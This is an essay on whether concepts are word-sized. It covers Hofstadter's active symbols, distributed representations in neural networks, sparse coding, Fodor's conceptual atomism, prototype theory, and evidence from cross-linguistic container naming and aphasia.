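# Are the units of thought the size of words? Symbols, distributed representations and the search for concepts in neural networks

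## What is being asked when one asks how large a unit of thought is?

Concepts are the parts that make up thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) treats this as relatively uncontroversial, but describes a long dispute over what kind of thing a concept is. Part of the dispute is about size. Someone who thinks "the waterfall has frozen" seems to combine an idea of waterfalls with an idea of freezing, and English has a word for each. The brain might have one item for each as well. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for a version of this view in 1979, proposing that thoughts consist of symbols that stand for concepts of roughly word size. In the 1980s, connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple neuron-like elements, held that a concept is a pattern of activity over many elements, and that the parts of the pattern may stand for things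 finer than any word. Engineers have since trained large networks that produce fluent language, and researchers can measure the activity inside them directly.

Cognitive scientists usually say that the parts of the thought about the waterfall correspond to representations inside the thinker. A representation is a state inside a brain or machine that stands for something and that the brain or machine uses as standing for it. Ice on a ledge carries information about last night's temperature, but it represents nothing to the ledge, because the ledge does nothing with the information. A thinker or system has a concept when it can treat many different cases as the same kind of thing, such as counting both Niagara and a trickle down a quarry wall as waterfalls.

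The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, uses a stricter definition, on which a concept is a mental representation that can figure in deliberate thought and recombine with others there, as the concept of birds combines with the concept of flying in "birds fly". Many mental categories don't meet this definition. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, but they need not have a representation of /r/ that they can think with. The looser definition suits networks better because it doesn't require settling first whether a network deliberates. Shea's example still shows that a system may sort its inputs by many categories that are not elements of any thought. He also distinguishes a concept from what he calls a conception, which is the body of information a person has about something, such as that waterfalls are loud and freeze in a hard winter. If all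 of that information counts as part of the concept, the concept is much larger than a word's dictionary meaning.

### Units, vectors and tokens

An artificial neural network consists of units, each of which has a single activity value at any moment. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a well-known 1988 critique of connectionism by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, describes how a typical unit works. The unit adds up the activity arriving along its input lines and changes its own state according to the sum, often depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity on that line counts. Learning changes the weights, which are the network's only lasting memory. In this technical sense, "unit" means only an element of the network, and whether a unit of thought is ever a unit of this kind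 is disputed.

An activation vector lists the activity values of all the units in one layer at one moment. For a layer of four units, it might be (2, 1, 0, 0). A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions among units. For example, (2, 1, 0, 0), (4, 2, 0, 0) and (6, 3, 0, 0) all lie along one direction, in which the first unit is twice as active as the second and the others are inactive. If moving further along a direction means more of some concept, such as coldness in a scene, the concept is linear in that network.

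Language models also have text tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model takes as single units of input or output. The model turns each token into a vector, and its successive layers change these vectors. "Waterfall" may be one token in one model and two in another. Engineers fix the token vocabulary before they train the model, so how a word splits into tokens is poor evidence about which concepts the trained model has.

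### Grain, layout and role

People usually frame the debate as "symbolic versus distributed", which conflates three questions. Grain is how much one representation stands for: less than a word's meaning, a word's meaning, a phrase's, or a whole proposition's. Layout is whether the representation takes up one network unit or many. Role is whether the representation keeps its identity from one thought to the next and combines with others by rules that depend on its form.

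The properties of being word-sized, single-unit and rule-governed need not go together, though the standard contrast between symbolic and subsymbolic models could easily suggest that they always do. *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation* (Eliasmith and Bechtel, 2003) describes this contrast. In symbolic models, the basic items have meanings, modellers often treat them as words, and explicit rules operate on them. In subsymbolic models, the basic items fall below the level of meaning, and only patterns over large populations of units can be interpreted.

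Whether a representation extends over many units is a separate question from whether it shares those units with other representations. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* reports that the philosopher Tim van Gelder found connectionists using "distributed" in several senses. In a weak sense, a representation is distributed if it extends over many units. But a mental image also extends over many neurons, and it would be odd to call it distributed for that reason alone. Van Gelder preferred a stronger sense, in which different items share the same units. This is close to the definition in Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations*, from the founding connectionist collection of 1986, where each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements and each element helps represent many entities. They contrasted this with a local representation, which uses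 one element for each entity. On their definition, a concept that had a thousand neurons to itself would be extended but not distributed.

The concept of a cup is about the size of a word, but it may occupy hundreds of units. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that this could happen in two ways. If the units mean nothing individually, there is one word-sized representation, and the number of units is a fact about hardware. If each unit instead carries a microfeature, a property such as "has a handle" that may be finer than anything English has a word for, the network has representations of two sizes at once. The unit for "has a handle" is then both a local representation of handles and part of the distributed representation of cups. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe "distributed" as a relation between two kinds of thing, such as concepts and neurons, much as "moving" describes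 an object relative to something else. A claim that a unit is local or distributed is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the concept.

A single unit may also stand for something larger than a word. *Distributed Representations* (Chris Olah, 2023) borrows examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe of different ways neurons could represent coloured shapes. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, which make sixteen kinds of object. The first code has one unit for each combination, so a single unit stands for a phrase, such as "red circle". This is as local as a code can be. The second code has four units for colours and four for shapes, so each unit stands for a word and each object needs two active units. The third code, the most distributed, gives each object an arbitrary on-off pattern over just four units, so only the whole pattern has a meaning, and that meaning is again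 the size of a phrase.

Olah thinks it is wrong to say that the code with sixteen units has a feature for red, even though a linear probe could detect red in it. Researchers often look for concepts with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property off the activity values by taking a weighted sum. Here a probe could add up the units for red circle, red square and the other red shapes. The definition of representation given above supports Olah, because nothing in the network uses redness as such unless a later part of it computes the same sum as the probe.

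Role is harder to see in a diagram than grain or layout. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain it with two toy machines that both infer A from "A and B", for example "the waterfall has frozen" from "the waterfall has frozen and the path is closed". The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression for the whole contains the expression for the part, and one rule covers every conjunction. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" with a connection to a node labelled "A". Activity in the first node causes activity in the second, but neither is part of the other, and each new conjunction needs its own node and connection. Erasing or swapping the labels would not affect how this machine runs, whereas changing the symbols on the tape changes what the classical machine does next.

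This comparison would hold even if each node were a pattern over a cluster of units. It also doesn't depend on how fine-grained the features are. "Has a handle" may belong to the analysis of CUP, but it is not part of CUP in the way that the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary". Classical theorists had already been breaking meanings and speech sounds into finer features for decades, so fine-grained features were not unique to either camp.

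Fodor and Pylyshyn were partisans, and it suited them to make the dispute about role, where they expected to win. But their opponents had already conceded much of the narrower point. Hinton and colleagues had written that distributed representations should be treated as one way of implementing the semantic networks and rule systems of earlier psychology, not as a rival to them, though they added that this implementation brings abilities of its own, such as recalling a whole item from part of its description.

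### Counting patterns

The number of concepts that a group of units can represent depends on how the concepts are laid out across the units. Suppose there are four units, each either on or off. A local code, with one unit per concept, can represent four concepts. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) compares such a code to a keyboard without a Shift key, where each key produces one character, and N units can represent at most N items. If each concept is instead a pattern with exactly two units on, the four units can represent six concepts, because there are six ways to choose two units from four. If any combination is allowed, including all four off, they can represent 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

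Using every combination makes a dense code, in which about half the units are on at any time. A sparse code is one in which only a small fraction are on, and four units are too few to illustrate it. With 100 units and 5 active, the number of patterns is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520.

The same hundred units would hold 100 concepts in a local code and 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30, in a dense one. The sparse code's 75 million patterns far outnumber the words in anyone's vocabulary, but they are far fewer than the dense code's because a unit that is rarely on conveys little information. Hinton and colleagues give the standard formula: a unit that is on with probability p conveys −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With logarithms to base 2, that is one bit when p is a half and about 0.29 of a bit when p is one in twenty.

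The drawback is that the patterns can become ambiguous when two concepts have to be active together, as the thought about the waterfall seems to require. With the same four units and two on for each concept, the six patterns could be assigned as follows: waterfall has units 1 and 2, frozen 3 and 4, river 1 and 3, flooded 2 and 4, lake 1 and 4, drained 2 and 3. "The waterfall has frozen", "the river has flooded" and "the lake has drained" each turn on all four units, so nothing in the state of the layer distinguishes them.

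Sparseness helps a great deal, as Foldiak and Endres note, but only if most of the patterns stay unused. Suppose a designer picks 10,000 of the 75 million patterns at random and assigns each to a concept. Two concepts with no units in common will together activate ten units, and those ten units also contain 250 other patterns. The chance that at least one of these patterns belongs to a third concept, making it seem present too, is about one in thirty. If the designer had used all 75 million patterns, every such pair would make 250 other concepts seem present. A network that must keep several concepts active at once can therefore use only part of the large capacity.

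A local code avoids that confusion but creates another. If waterfall, river, frozen and flooded each have a unit, all four units are on when the waterfall has frozen and the river has flooded, and also when the waterfall has flooded and the river has frozen. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem, because the code does not specify which condition belongs to which thing. One remedy is to set aside a unit for every combination, such as "frozen waterfall", which changes the grain from the word to the phrase. But a thousand things and a thousand conditions take 2,000 units if represented separately and a million if represented in combination. Grain and layout can vary independently in principle, but in a network with a limited number of units, the choice of one limits the choice of the other.

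The question matters for interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside trained networks, because any search for a concept assumes something about the concept's size and form. A search limited to single units, or to directions that match an English word, will miss whatever the network stores in another form. *Relational Composition* (2024) also raises the possibility that some vectors only point to information held elsewhere and so have no meaning of their own.

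## Why did Hofstadter think the symbols of thought are about the size of words?

Hofstadter made his case about the size of concepts in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about mathematical logic, self-reference and minds. In Chapter XI, "Brains and Thoughts", he asks how the firing of neurons could amount to thinking. In *Book Review*, the philosopher Davis finds two questions in the book: how neural firing gives rise to the activity of symbols, and whether that activity can be described without mentioning neurons. If it can, a machine with no neurons could in principle have the same thoughts. Hofstadter hoped that such a description was possible, so he needed something between the neuron and the thought. He first argued that such a thing exists, then asked how large it is.

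### From neurons to active symbols

Hofstadter's argument starts from the limits of a single neuron. A neuron sums its inputs much as a unit in a neural network does, and it has only one output line, so it cannot send different messages to different neighbours. Hofstadter thought a concept needs that ability. The idea of a waterfall may call up the idea of noise at one time and the idea of a power station at another, depending on what else the person is thinking about. He concluded that individual neurons are poor candidates for concepts.

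Groups of neurons looked more promising, but the evidence about where the brain stores memories was confusing. The psychologist Karl Lashley had trained rats to run mazes and then cut out parts of their cortex. The rats got worse roughly in proportion to how much he removed, and it hardly mattered where he cut. But when the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield touched an electrode to small spots on his patients' exposed brains, some of them relived particular scenes, which seemed to show that memories are stored in specific places. Psychologists have since disputed whether these were real memories. Hofstadter suggested that the brain might keep several copies of each memory in different places, or that it might rebuild a memory through activity spread over a wide area, which stimulating a single spot could still set off. He compared the second possibility to a telephone network, which can route a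 call around a damaged exchange.

He then turned to vision, from about page 345. Some cells early in the visual system respond to a spot of light or an edge at a certain angle, and cells further along respond to more complicated patterns. If the series continued far enough, it might end in a "grandmother cell", which fires only when a person's grandmother comes into view. Hofstadter doubted that it ends in a single cell, a question that researchers later studied by recording from human neurons. But people recognise their grandmothers from the front and from behind, with or without a hat, near and far away. Each view excites different cells in the eye, yet the recognition is the same, so he thought that many different patterns of activity must lead to one result. He supposed that they all activate a module, a group of neurons that other activity can trigger as a whole, and that every concept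 has one.

That last step is the weakest in the chapter. If a child says "Hello, Grandma" to all of these views, the pathways from them must meet somewhere, at the latest in the muscles that produce the greeting, but they needn't meet in a module reserved for grandmother. The activity for grandmother might overlap heavily with that for her sister, with no part of the brain active for only one of them. Hofstadter was aware of the problem. He asked whether a neuron can belong to several modules, how far the modules overlap, and whether they lie in the same places in different people's heads, but left these questions open.

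Hofstadter called the modules symbols. An active symbol, in his sense, is a group of neurons that realises a concept. When enough of its neurons fire, the group can help to trigger other such groups. A classical symbol, such as a word on the tape of Fodor and Pylyshyn's toy machine, does nothing until a rule acts on it.

Hofstadter also thought that active symbols have meaning because the patterns in which they trigger one another match the way things go in the world, or could go in a world like it. When someone imagines a glass sliding off a table, the symbol for falling becomes active, then perhaps the symbol for breaking, in the same order as the events would happen. Nothing in those events corresponds to one neuron setting off another. On his account, a symbol therefore has to be at least large enough for its activity to match something outside the head.

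### Brush strokes

A lower limit on the size of symbols doesn't determine how large they can be. There might be a symbol for waterfalls in general, another for Niagara Falls, and even one for a whole proposition about Niagara Falls. Hofstadter's evidence, which he gives around page 350, comes from language. People can put most of their thoughts into sentences, and sentences consist of what he calls "quasi-atomic components", which are about the size of words. He compares these components to a painter's brush strokes and guesses that thought is probably made of the same components. A symbol would then correspond, roughly, to anything for which a person has a word, a stock phrase or a proper name. A more complicated idea, such as a problem in a love affair, would be a long sequence of symbols triggering one another, with no single symbol for the whole idea.

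His examples show that "about the size of words" is a loose measure. "Waterfall" is one word made of two others, while "Niagara Falls" is two words for one thing. The ending "-ed" is less than a word, and "to catch up with" is four words that act as one verb. Speakers reuse all of these pieces without taking them apart. This is presumably why he wrote "quasi-atomic", since people can use "waterfall" without thinking about the water in it, even though they can easily see it there.

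The argument against units larger than words is strong. A person who knows 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs can form 1,000 × 100 × 1,000, or 100 million, simple sentences such as "dogs chase cats", and can understand nearly all of the sensible ones at first hearing. Nobody could have a ready-made symbol for each. The argument is much weaker against smaller units, because the meanings of words may break into finer parts that don't appear separately in speech. Hofstadter offered the step from language to thought as a reasonable supposition, and philosophers and psychologists have since tested it in several ways.

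Davis complained that the book ignores the analogy between thought and overt speech. He thought a theory of mind should begin with this analogy and ask how thoughts might be related to one another as sentences are. The complaint may be fair to the book's larger theory, which relies on formal systems, but it is hard to reconcile with the passage on the size of symbols, where nearly all the evidence comes from speech.

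Even within language, a concept has no fixed level of detail. Hofstadter illustrates this with a list that runs from a publication, to a newspaper, to the *San Francisco Chronicle*, to one day's edition of it, to his own copy, and finally to that copy as it was when he first picked it up. Most items are both an instance of the item before and a class containing the item after. He thought that one symbol could play both roles, depending on what else was active, and that a new symbol for an instance could gradually split off from the symbol for its class. The first few items have short names and the last needs a clause, but nothing else marks where symbols stop.

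### His own qualifications

Hofstadter called the idea that each concept has its own fixed group of neurons "almost certainly false", and thought that a single neuron probably serves hundreds of symbols. If so, a symbol must be more than a set of cells. It might be a set of cells together with a way of firing, so that the same cells could take part in one symbol now and another a moment later, much as the same water carries ripples from several stones.

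Hofstadter's symbols are therefore about the size of words, but each is spread across many neurons. Symbols for different concepts share neurons, which makes them distributed in the strong sense that Hinton and colleagues defined seven years later. This sharing also makes the pattern of activity ambiguous when several symbols are active at once.

Hofstadter also thought that a symbol that was merely on or off would convey too little, so he supposed that active symbols need parameters that set how they are active. For example, the symbol for a waterfall is presumably active in a different way when someone thinks that the waterfall has frozen than when they think that it is deafening. He didn't expect anyone to activate a single symbol by itself, because each is bound up with many others. He thought a symbol's identity lies in its links, meaning what it can trigger and what can trigger it.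 He thought symbols were still distinguishable, just as people can tell the males and females of a species apart even though they exist only together.

Hofstadter also thought the size of symbols varies with experience. Symbols that are often active together can fuse, so a pianist who often thinks about piano sonatas may have one symbol where a casual listener has to combine "piano" and "sonata". (Researchers who extract features from trained networks have had to deal with fused features too.) Because a brain can always form new symbols, by fusing old ones or by splitting an instance from its class, Hofstadter held that its potential symbols cannot be counted.

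Symbols can share neurons and still be about the size of words, because the size of a concept is separate from how it is laid out in the brain. But if symbols can also fuse and can't be counted, the claim about size describes most symbols rather than all of them, and it is harder to test. If a symbol has no neurons of its own, never acts alone and belongs to no finite list, it isn't obvious what a neuroscientist who doubted its existence should look for. Davis had a related worry. He found the book's levels of description illuminating, but thought that the image of thoughts "floating" on the brain's hardware was still a metaphor, and that the reader is left waiting for a description of the brain that nobody has yet discovered.

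### A being that reads thoughts off neurons

Towards the end of the next chapter, around page 385, Hofstadter comes closest to saying what that description would look like. He imagines a being that can inspect someone's brain neuron by neuron and wants to report what the person thinks and believes. He holds that the being could succeed because a description at the level of symbols exists, though it would not be a list of beliefs.

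One reason is that people form many of their beliefs only when something prompts them. A man asked whether there is a grand piano at the foot of Niagara Falls will say no at once, though he has never considered the matter. Beliefs of this kind make up most of what he believes, and a list of them would never end. His answers to harder questions may also depend on his mood or on what someone has just told him. The being would therefore have to write a probabilistic catalogue of the symbols likely to become active, and the beliefs likely to form, in different circumstances. Hofstadter thought that leaving out the circumstances would be as silly as describing the children a person could have without mentioning the other parent.

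The thought experiment partly answers Davis. If a catalogue written in terms of symbols predicted what people think and say nearly as well as the full record of their neurons, that would be good evidence for a level of symbols. If the being had to consult the neurons for every prediction, the level would be an illusion. One snapshot of a brain is also not enough to find a symbol, because the catalogue describes what happens across many situations.

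It would be weaker evidence about size, because Hofstadter's being also describes the circumstances at a high level, in terms such as "someone asks him about Niagara Falls". A catalogue whose entries begin with words is likely to divide the brain's activity into word-sized pieces even if the brain doesn't. To rule this out, the being would have to compare how well catalogues written at several levels of detail predict.

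### Against passive symbols

Three years later Hofstadter used the theory to criticize the artificial intelligence research of his day. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, held that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols, meaning tokens that a program stores, copies and compares. In *Artificial Intelligence: Subcognition as Computation*, Hofstadter (1982) objected that such tokens are passive, because they do nothing until a program moves them, and that nothing in a brain plays the program's role. He argued that teams of neurons instead trigger other teams, as groups of ants in a colony do, and that symbols are what an observer sees when looking at the teams from far enough away. The paper has a more combative title, "Waking Up from the Boolean Dream", in Cut the Knot's *Metamagical Themas*, a list of the contents of his later essay collection. That title refers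 to George Boole's dream that the laws of thought are rules for combining propositions.

Simon had said that everything interesting in cognition happens on timescales longer than a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognise one's mother. Hofstadter replied that everything interesting happens on shorter ones. He called the fast, unconscious activity that ends in a recognition "subcognition", and he thought that a program given ready-made symbols skipped this activity, which was the hard part.

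Hofstadter still thought that symbols were roughly the concepts people have words for. The dispute was about what underlies them, and on that question he was close to the connectionists, who also wanted concepts to emerge from many small events that follow no rules about concepts.

Hofstadter tried to build the kind of system he wanted. *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter, 1984) proposed a program for making analogies that would depend on the statistical effects of many "codelets", small pieces of code that interact partly at random. In a typical problem, "abc" changes to "abd", and the program has to change "ijk" in the same way. Most people answer "ijl", because they see the change as replacing the last letter with its successor. Codelets build and dismantle such interpretations of the letters until one prevails.

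According to Wikipedia's *Douglas Hofstadter*, his research group's programs became known as "active symbols" architectures. In these programs, the currently active concepts bias the parallel work, activity spreads from each concept to its neighbours, and a "mental temperature" controls how random the process is. Copycat shows that a program's concepts can compete and trigger one another without a central process applying rules. It doesn't test how large concepts are, because the programmers wrote in concepts such as "successor" and "last" by hand. Testing whether concepts of that size form by themselves out of smaller events would require a system that learns.

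### Chunks with and without names

By 2001 Hofstadter had dropped the upper limit on size. *Presidential Lectures*, a reprint of his essay "Analogy as the Core of Cognition", describes a lifelong process of chunking, in which the mind combines small concepts into larger ones and then combines those in turn. Experienced chess players remember complicated positions far better than beginners because they see groups of pieces rather than single ones. Hofstadter's hunch is that nobody remembers infancy because babies, like beginners at chess, have concepts too small to frame a whole event.

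The essay lists chunks ranging from single words such as "chair" and "clock", through compounds like "station wagon" and short phrases like "rush-hour traffic", to phrases as long as "damned if you do, damned if you don't". It also includes proverbs, since a situation can bring one to mind as directly as a piece of furniture brings "chair". In Hofstadter's view, there are "speak-of-the-devil situations" just as there are chairs, and a speaker recognises both by analogy with earlier cases.

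Slips of the tongue are his best evidence that stored phrases compete as units. Speakers sometimes merge "mop" and "broom" into "brop". They also merge whole sentences, as in "We'll pull no stops unturned", which combines "We'll leave no stone unturned" with "We'll pull out all the stops". The second slip suggests that both idioms came to mind whole. But they were spliced between words, so they must still have been made up of separate words. A phrase can apparently be one unit when a speaker chooses it and several when the speaker says it, so the size of the unit may change while a sentence is being produced.

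The essay also argues against the idea that each word has one neat concept behind it. A "shadow" can be a dark shape on the ground, but the dry land behind a mountain range lies in a rain shadow, and a daughter can swim in the shadow of a mother who was an Olympic swimmer. Hofstadter adds the bare patch under a tree after a snowfall and the gap that a war leaves in later generations. In most of these cases something blocks a flow, though that is a stretch for the swimmer, and he finds no sharp line between the ordinary uses and the new ones. He compares a typical word's meaning to a molecule with several nuclei inside one irregular cloud. English uses one verb, "to know", for knowing facts and knowing people, while some other languages use two. "Know" may therefore have one concept behind it or several close together, and we can't tell which by counting words.

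Some chunks, at the far end of the scale, have no name. Hofstadter once drove all night from Stockholm to a Danish fishing village to meet a friend, and waited at the tip of a long pier in the romantic hope that the friend would spot him there. Some fifteen years later he was trying to make an English word out of the letters of the surname "Kolodner". He hoped to find one beginning with a silent "k", and as that hope faded, he suddenly remembered the pier. He takes this to show that the episode was stored as one node, which memory can retrieve whole and then unpack into the drive, the letters, the pier and the disappointment. Members of his research group, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, even say that the memory of a single event is as genuine a concept as the blurred memory of a hundred similar ones.

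The anecdote doesn't establish this, because a feeling of fading hope might have come back first and brought back the rest piece by piece, which would probably feel the same to the person remembering. Still, if Hofstadter is right about the pier, his 1979 rule of thumb no longer holds, because the episode is a unit of thought with no word or stock phrase for it.

Hofstadter still gives words a special role, because people get much of their stock of chunks from language and culture. He thinks that people easily see what they have a label for and often miss what they don't. Bach may well have had backlogs and burnout, but Hofstadter doubts that he perceived them as such. On this view, concepts are often the size of words partly because people learn so many of them from words, and there is less reason to expect word-sized concepts in an animal or an infant.

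## Are word meanings atoms, and is thought cut up the way language is?

Hofstadter judged the size of symbols by the size of the pieces in which people speak. That works only if word meanings are not built from smaller parts that people actually think with, and if thought divides roughly where vocabulary does. Fodor, the critic of connectionism, spent much of his career arguing that word meanings have no parts. The second condition is more a matter for experiment, and researchers have studied it in speakers of different languages and in people who have lost the use of language.

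### Killing and causing to die

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that people think in an inner system of symbols with its own vocabulary and grammar, distinct from English or any other spoken language. On this view, someone who believes that the waterfall has frozen has a sentence of this inner language in mind. The language of thought hypothesis requires basic symbols but doesn't specify their size. They could be much finer than English words, just as a computer chip's instructions are finer than the commands a programmer types.

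Fodor came to believe in conceptual atomism, the view that nearly every concept expressed by a single word is an atom with no other concepts inside it. Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, report his principle that having one concept never requires having any other. On this principle, a person could have the concept of killing without the concept of dying. Fodor rejected theories that make concepts out of definitions, prototypes or whole systems of belief, partly because they all make one concept depend on others.

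The traditional alternative is that many words have definitions. If "kill" means "cause to die", that explains why Mary must be dead if John killed her. But good definitions are hard to find. Fodor pointed out in 1970 that an attacker can cause his victim to die on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday, but it is odd to say that the attacker killed him on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday. Pitt (1999), in *In defense of definitions*, recounts a similar problem with colours. Whatever is blue is coloured, but there is no further property one could add to "coloured" to get "blue".

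Fodor, Garrett and colleagues proposed in *Against definitions* (1980) that people rely on separate rules instead. One rule would license the step from "killed" to "died", and another the step from "blue" to "coloured", without either word's meaning having parts. They also looked for signs that people unpack definitions as they understand sentences. If "kill" is really "cause to die", then "John killed Mary" contains a hidden clause whose subject is "Mary", and "Mary" is less closely tied to "John" grammatically than it appears to be. "John hit Mary" has no such clause. When people rate how closely the words in each sentence are related, they should therefore give "John" and "Mary" a lower rating if the verb is "killed".

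The psychologist Willem Levelt had used ratings of this kind to study sentence structure. Fodor and his co-authors first checked that the ratings reflected differences of meaning that the surface grammar hides. For example, John is related to an actual apple if he ate one, but not if he merely wanted one, and the ratings differed accordingly. They also differed between "all of the men left" and "none of the men left", but not between verbs like "kill" and verbs like "hit". The team concluded that people don't understand "kill" through a definition.

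Pitt objects that none of the sentences used for the check had their hidden structure inside a word. The method might have been unable to detect such structure, so he gives the negative result no weight. That seems too strong, because if a method detects two rather different hidden relations but not a third, this is some evidence against the third, though how much depends on how small a difference the ratings could have detected. A harder problem for Fodor is that the parts of a common word's meaning might have fused through use, as Hofstadter thought symbols do. A listener could then understand "kill" in one step and still go back to its parts when asked whether a doctor who withheld treatment killed the patient.

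Pitt also distinguishes a word that has no definition from a word whose meaning has no structure. "Blue" may contain the idea of colour even if nobody can state what else it contains, so word meanings could have parts even if attempts to define words fail. He argues that parts explain things which separate rules only record. "Male father" sounds redundant because being male is already part of being a father. Rules also group unlike cases together. The step from "Bob has two parents" to "Bob has fewer than six parents" would need the same kind of rule as the step from "blue" to "coloured", although it depends on arithmetic rather than the meaning of a word. These are good reasons to prefer one theory of English over another, but a brain might still store a long, untidy list of rules.

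### Buy, kill and bird

Several researchers have proposed that word meanings are built from smaller parts. In the 1970s Roger Schank, who was trying to make computers understand stories, represented verbs with eleven primitive acts. One of them, ATRANS, is a transfer of an abstract relation such as ownership. "Mary bought a book from John" becomes two such transfers, of the book from John to Mary and of money from Mary to John, each the reason for the other. "John sold Mary a book" becomes the same pair. A program given a few rules about the consequences of ATRANS can therefore work out who has the book now, whichever verb the story used. But the primitives leave out nuances. "Stroll" and "march" both reduce to a change of place, so the program loses the difference unless it records it in some other way.

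The linguist Anna Wierzbicka looks for basic meanings among ordinary words, such as "someone", "do", "happen", "because" and "die". She thinks every language can express these meanings, which she calls semantic primes, and no language can define them in simpler terms. Her list has grown from fourteen in 1972 to about sixty-five. In this vocabulary, "kill" means roughly that someone did something to someone else, that because of this something happened to the other person's body, and that because of this the person died. "Cause to die" also covers a clerk who causes a death by sending an ambulance to the wrong street, but the clause about the body excludes that case. So "cause to die" may have failed as a definition partly because it was too short. But even if a paraphrase matches speakers' judgements perfectly, they may not think through it when they hear the word.

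Wierzbicka's primes are the meanings of words. If people thought in them, the units of thought would in one sense be the size of words, but there would be only a few dozen of them, and the meanings of most words would be short texts written in those primes.

In prototype theory, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, concepts have parts but no definitions. People judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and they are quicker to agree that it is a bird. The theory explains this with weighted features. Suppose having feathers counts for 4 points, flying for 3, laying eggs for 2 and singing for 1, and anything with at least 5 points is a bird. A robin scores 10 and a penguin 6, so both are birds, but the robin is more typical. A bat scores 3 and is not a bird. No single feature is needed, so we should expect the concept to lack a definition.

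Fodor's main objection was that prototypes don't combine the way thoughts do. A typical pet is something like a dog and a typical fish something like a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. People could know this from having seen goldfish in bowls, but memory explains less well how they understand new combinations, for which they have no examples to remember.

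Even if prototype theory is right about what the concept of a bird contains, people could still think with the whole concept as a unit, just as a mechanic fits a wheel to a car as one piece even though it has spokes. Hofstadter could accept parts of this kind, because his view requires only that people mostly combine whole concepts, and his comparison of word meanings to irregular clouds suggests that he would have accepted them.

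### Could anyone be born with the concept of a carburettor?

Atomism led Fodor to conclude that nearly all the concepts that words express are innate, including the concept of a carburettor. Most people found this absurd. Fodor assumed that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about it and testing the hypothesis against examples. To learn "green", a child would have to guess that the word applies to green things, but a child who can make that guess already has the concept. People could therefore learn a complex concept by assembling it from others, but they could never learn an atom, and on the atomist view nearly all the concepts that words express are atoms.

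In a discussion recorded by Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), Fodor described this as an argument that concept learning is impossible, and remarked that many people disliked it. Rey (2018), in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, calls the position Fodor's "mad dog nativism". Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, note that the position has had few supporters, but that critics have found it hard to say exactly where the argument goes wrong. They think most of the replies stay too close to how Fodor set up the problem.

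Fodor later loosened the connection between atoms and innateness. In his 1998 book *Concepts* he asked why people get the concept of a doorknob from meeting doorknobs and not, say, giraffes. If experience simply switched an atom on, any experience might do. He answered that to be a doorknob is just to be the kind of thing that strikes human minds in a certain way once they have met typical doorknobs. People would then be born with a disposition to be struck that way, rather than with the concept. In 2008 he added that a learner might learn a stereotype in the ordinary way, after which some brain process other than reasoning leads from the stereotype to the concept.

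This is much easier to believe than the claim that the concept of a carburettor is innate, but it leaves the last step almost entirely unexplained. It also weakens the original argument, because it allows people to acquire unstructured concepts without first stating a hypothesis about them. Anyone who accepts this has less reason to think that atoms must be either innate or impossible.

### Sixty containers

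Languages group the same things differently. English has "chair" for a seat for one person and "sofa" for a longer one. Chinese uses *yizi* for hard seats and groups upholstered armchairs with sofas. If concepts follow words, English and Chinese speakers should also think about furniture differently.

Barbara Malt and colleagues tested this in 1999 with sixty common containers for products such as shampoo, peanut butter and juice. Speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese named each container and sorted the set into piles by physical, functional or overall similarity. English speakers most often said "jar" for nineteen of the objects, "bottle" for sixteen and "container" for fifteen. The most common Spanish name, *frasco*, covered twenty-eight objects. The most common Chinese name, *ping*, covered forty, including most of those English speakers called jars or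 bottles.

The three groups differed much less in how they sorted the containers than in how they named them. A Chinese speaker who uses one name for a jam jar and a wine bottle sees about as much difference between them as an English speaker does. Names within a language also didn't follow similarity closely, probably because they depend on history as well. A manufacturer may sell a new product in an odd plastic pack and call it a bottle, and people keep using the name.

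The study is strong evidence against the idea that people see only the similarities they have words for. It is weaker evidence about concepts, because sorting measures similarity, and an atomist will say that having a concept is something else. English speakers might have a concept of bottles that Chinese speakers lack, and use it in remembering and reasoning, even though both groups see the same similarities among the objects. But the atomist would then need evidence, apart from the naming, that English speakers have this extra concept.

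### Thinking after language is gone

People with severe aphasia have lost much of their ability to use or understand language, usually because of a stroke. If thoughts were made of words, they should also have lost much of their ability to think. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review many cases of people who had lost both vocabulary and grammar but could still do mathematics, reason about causes, plan, find their way around and work out what someone else believed. Some could still judge the meaning of objects and events. This last ability is the most relevant here because it suggests that people can still know what things are after losing the words for them.

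Brain imaging of healthy people supports the same conclusion. Researchers first locate each person's language areas by comparing brain activity during reading or listening with activity during a similar task without meaningful language. They then measure activity in those areas during other tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues report that arithmetic, logic problems, reading computer code, thinking about other people's minds, and making judgements about objects and events produce little activity in the language areas and rely on other parts of the brain.

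Adults with aphasia used language for decades before they lost it, so they may be using concepts they first learned from words. Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign are a better test, because some go for years with almost no language. They can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and acquire detailed knowledge of the world, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. Language probably does help, since children do better on certain problems after learning a word for "same", or when an experimenter calls the bigger of two objects "daddy" and the smaller one "baby".

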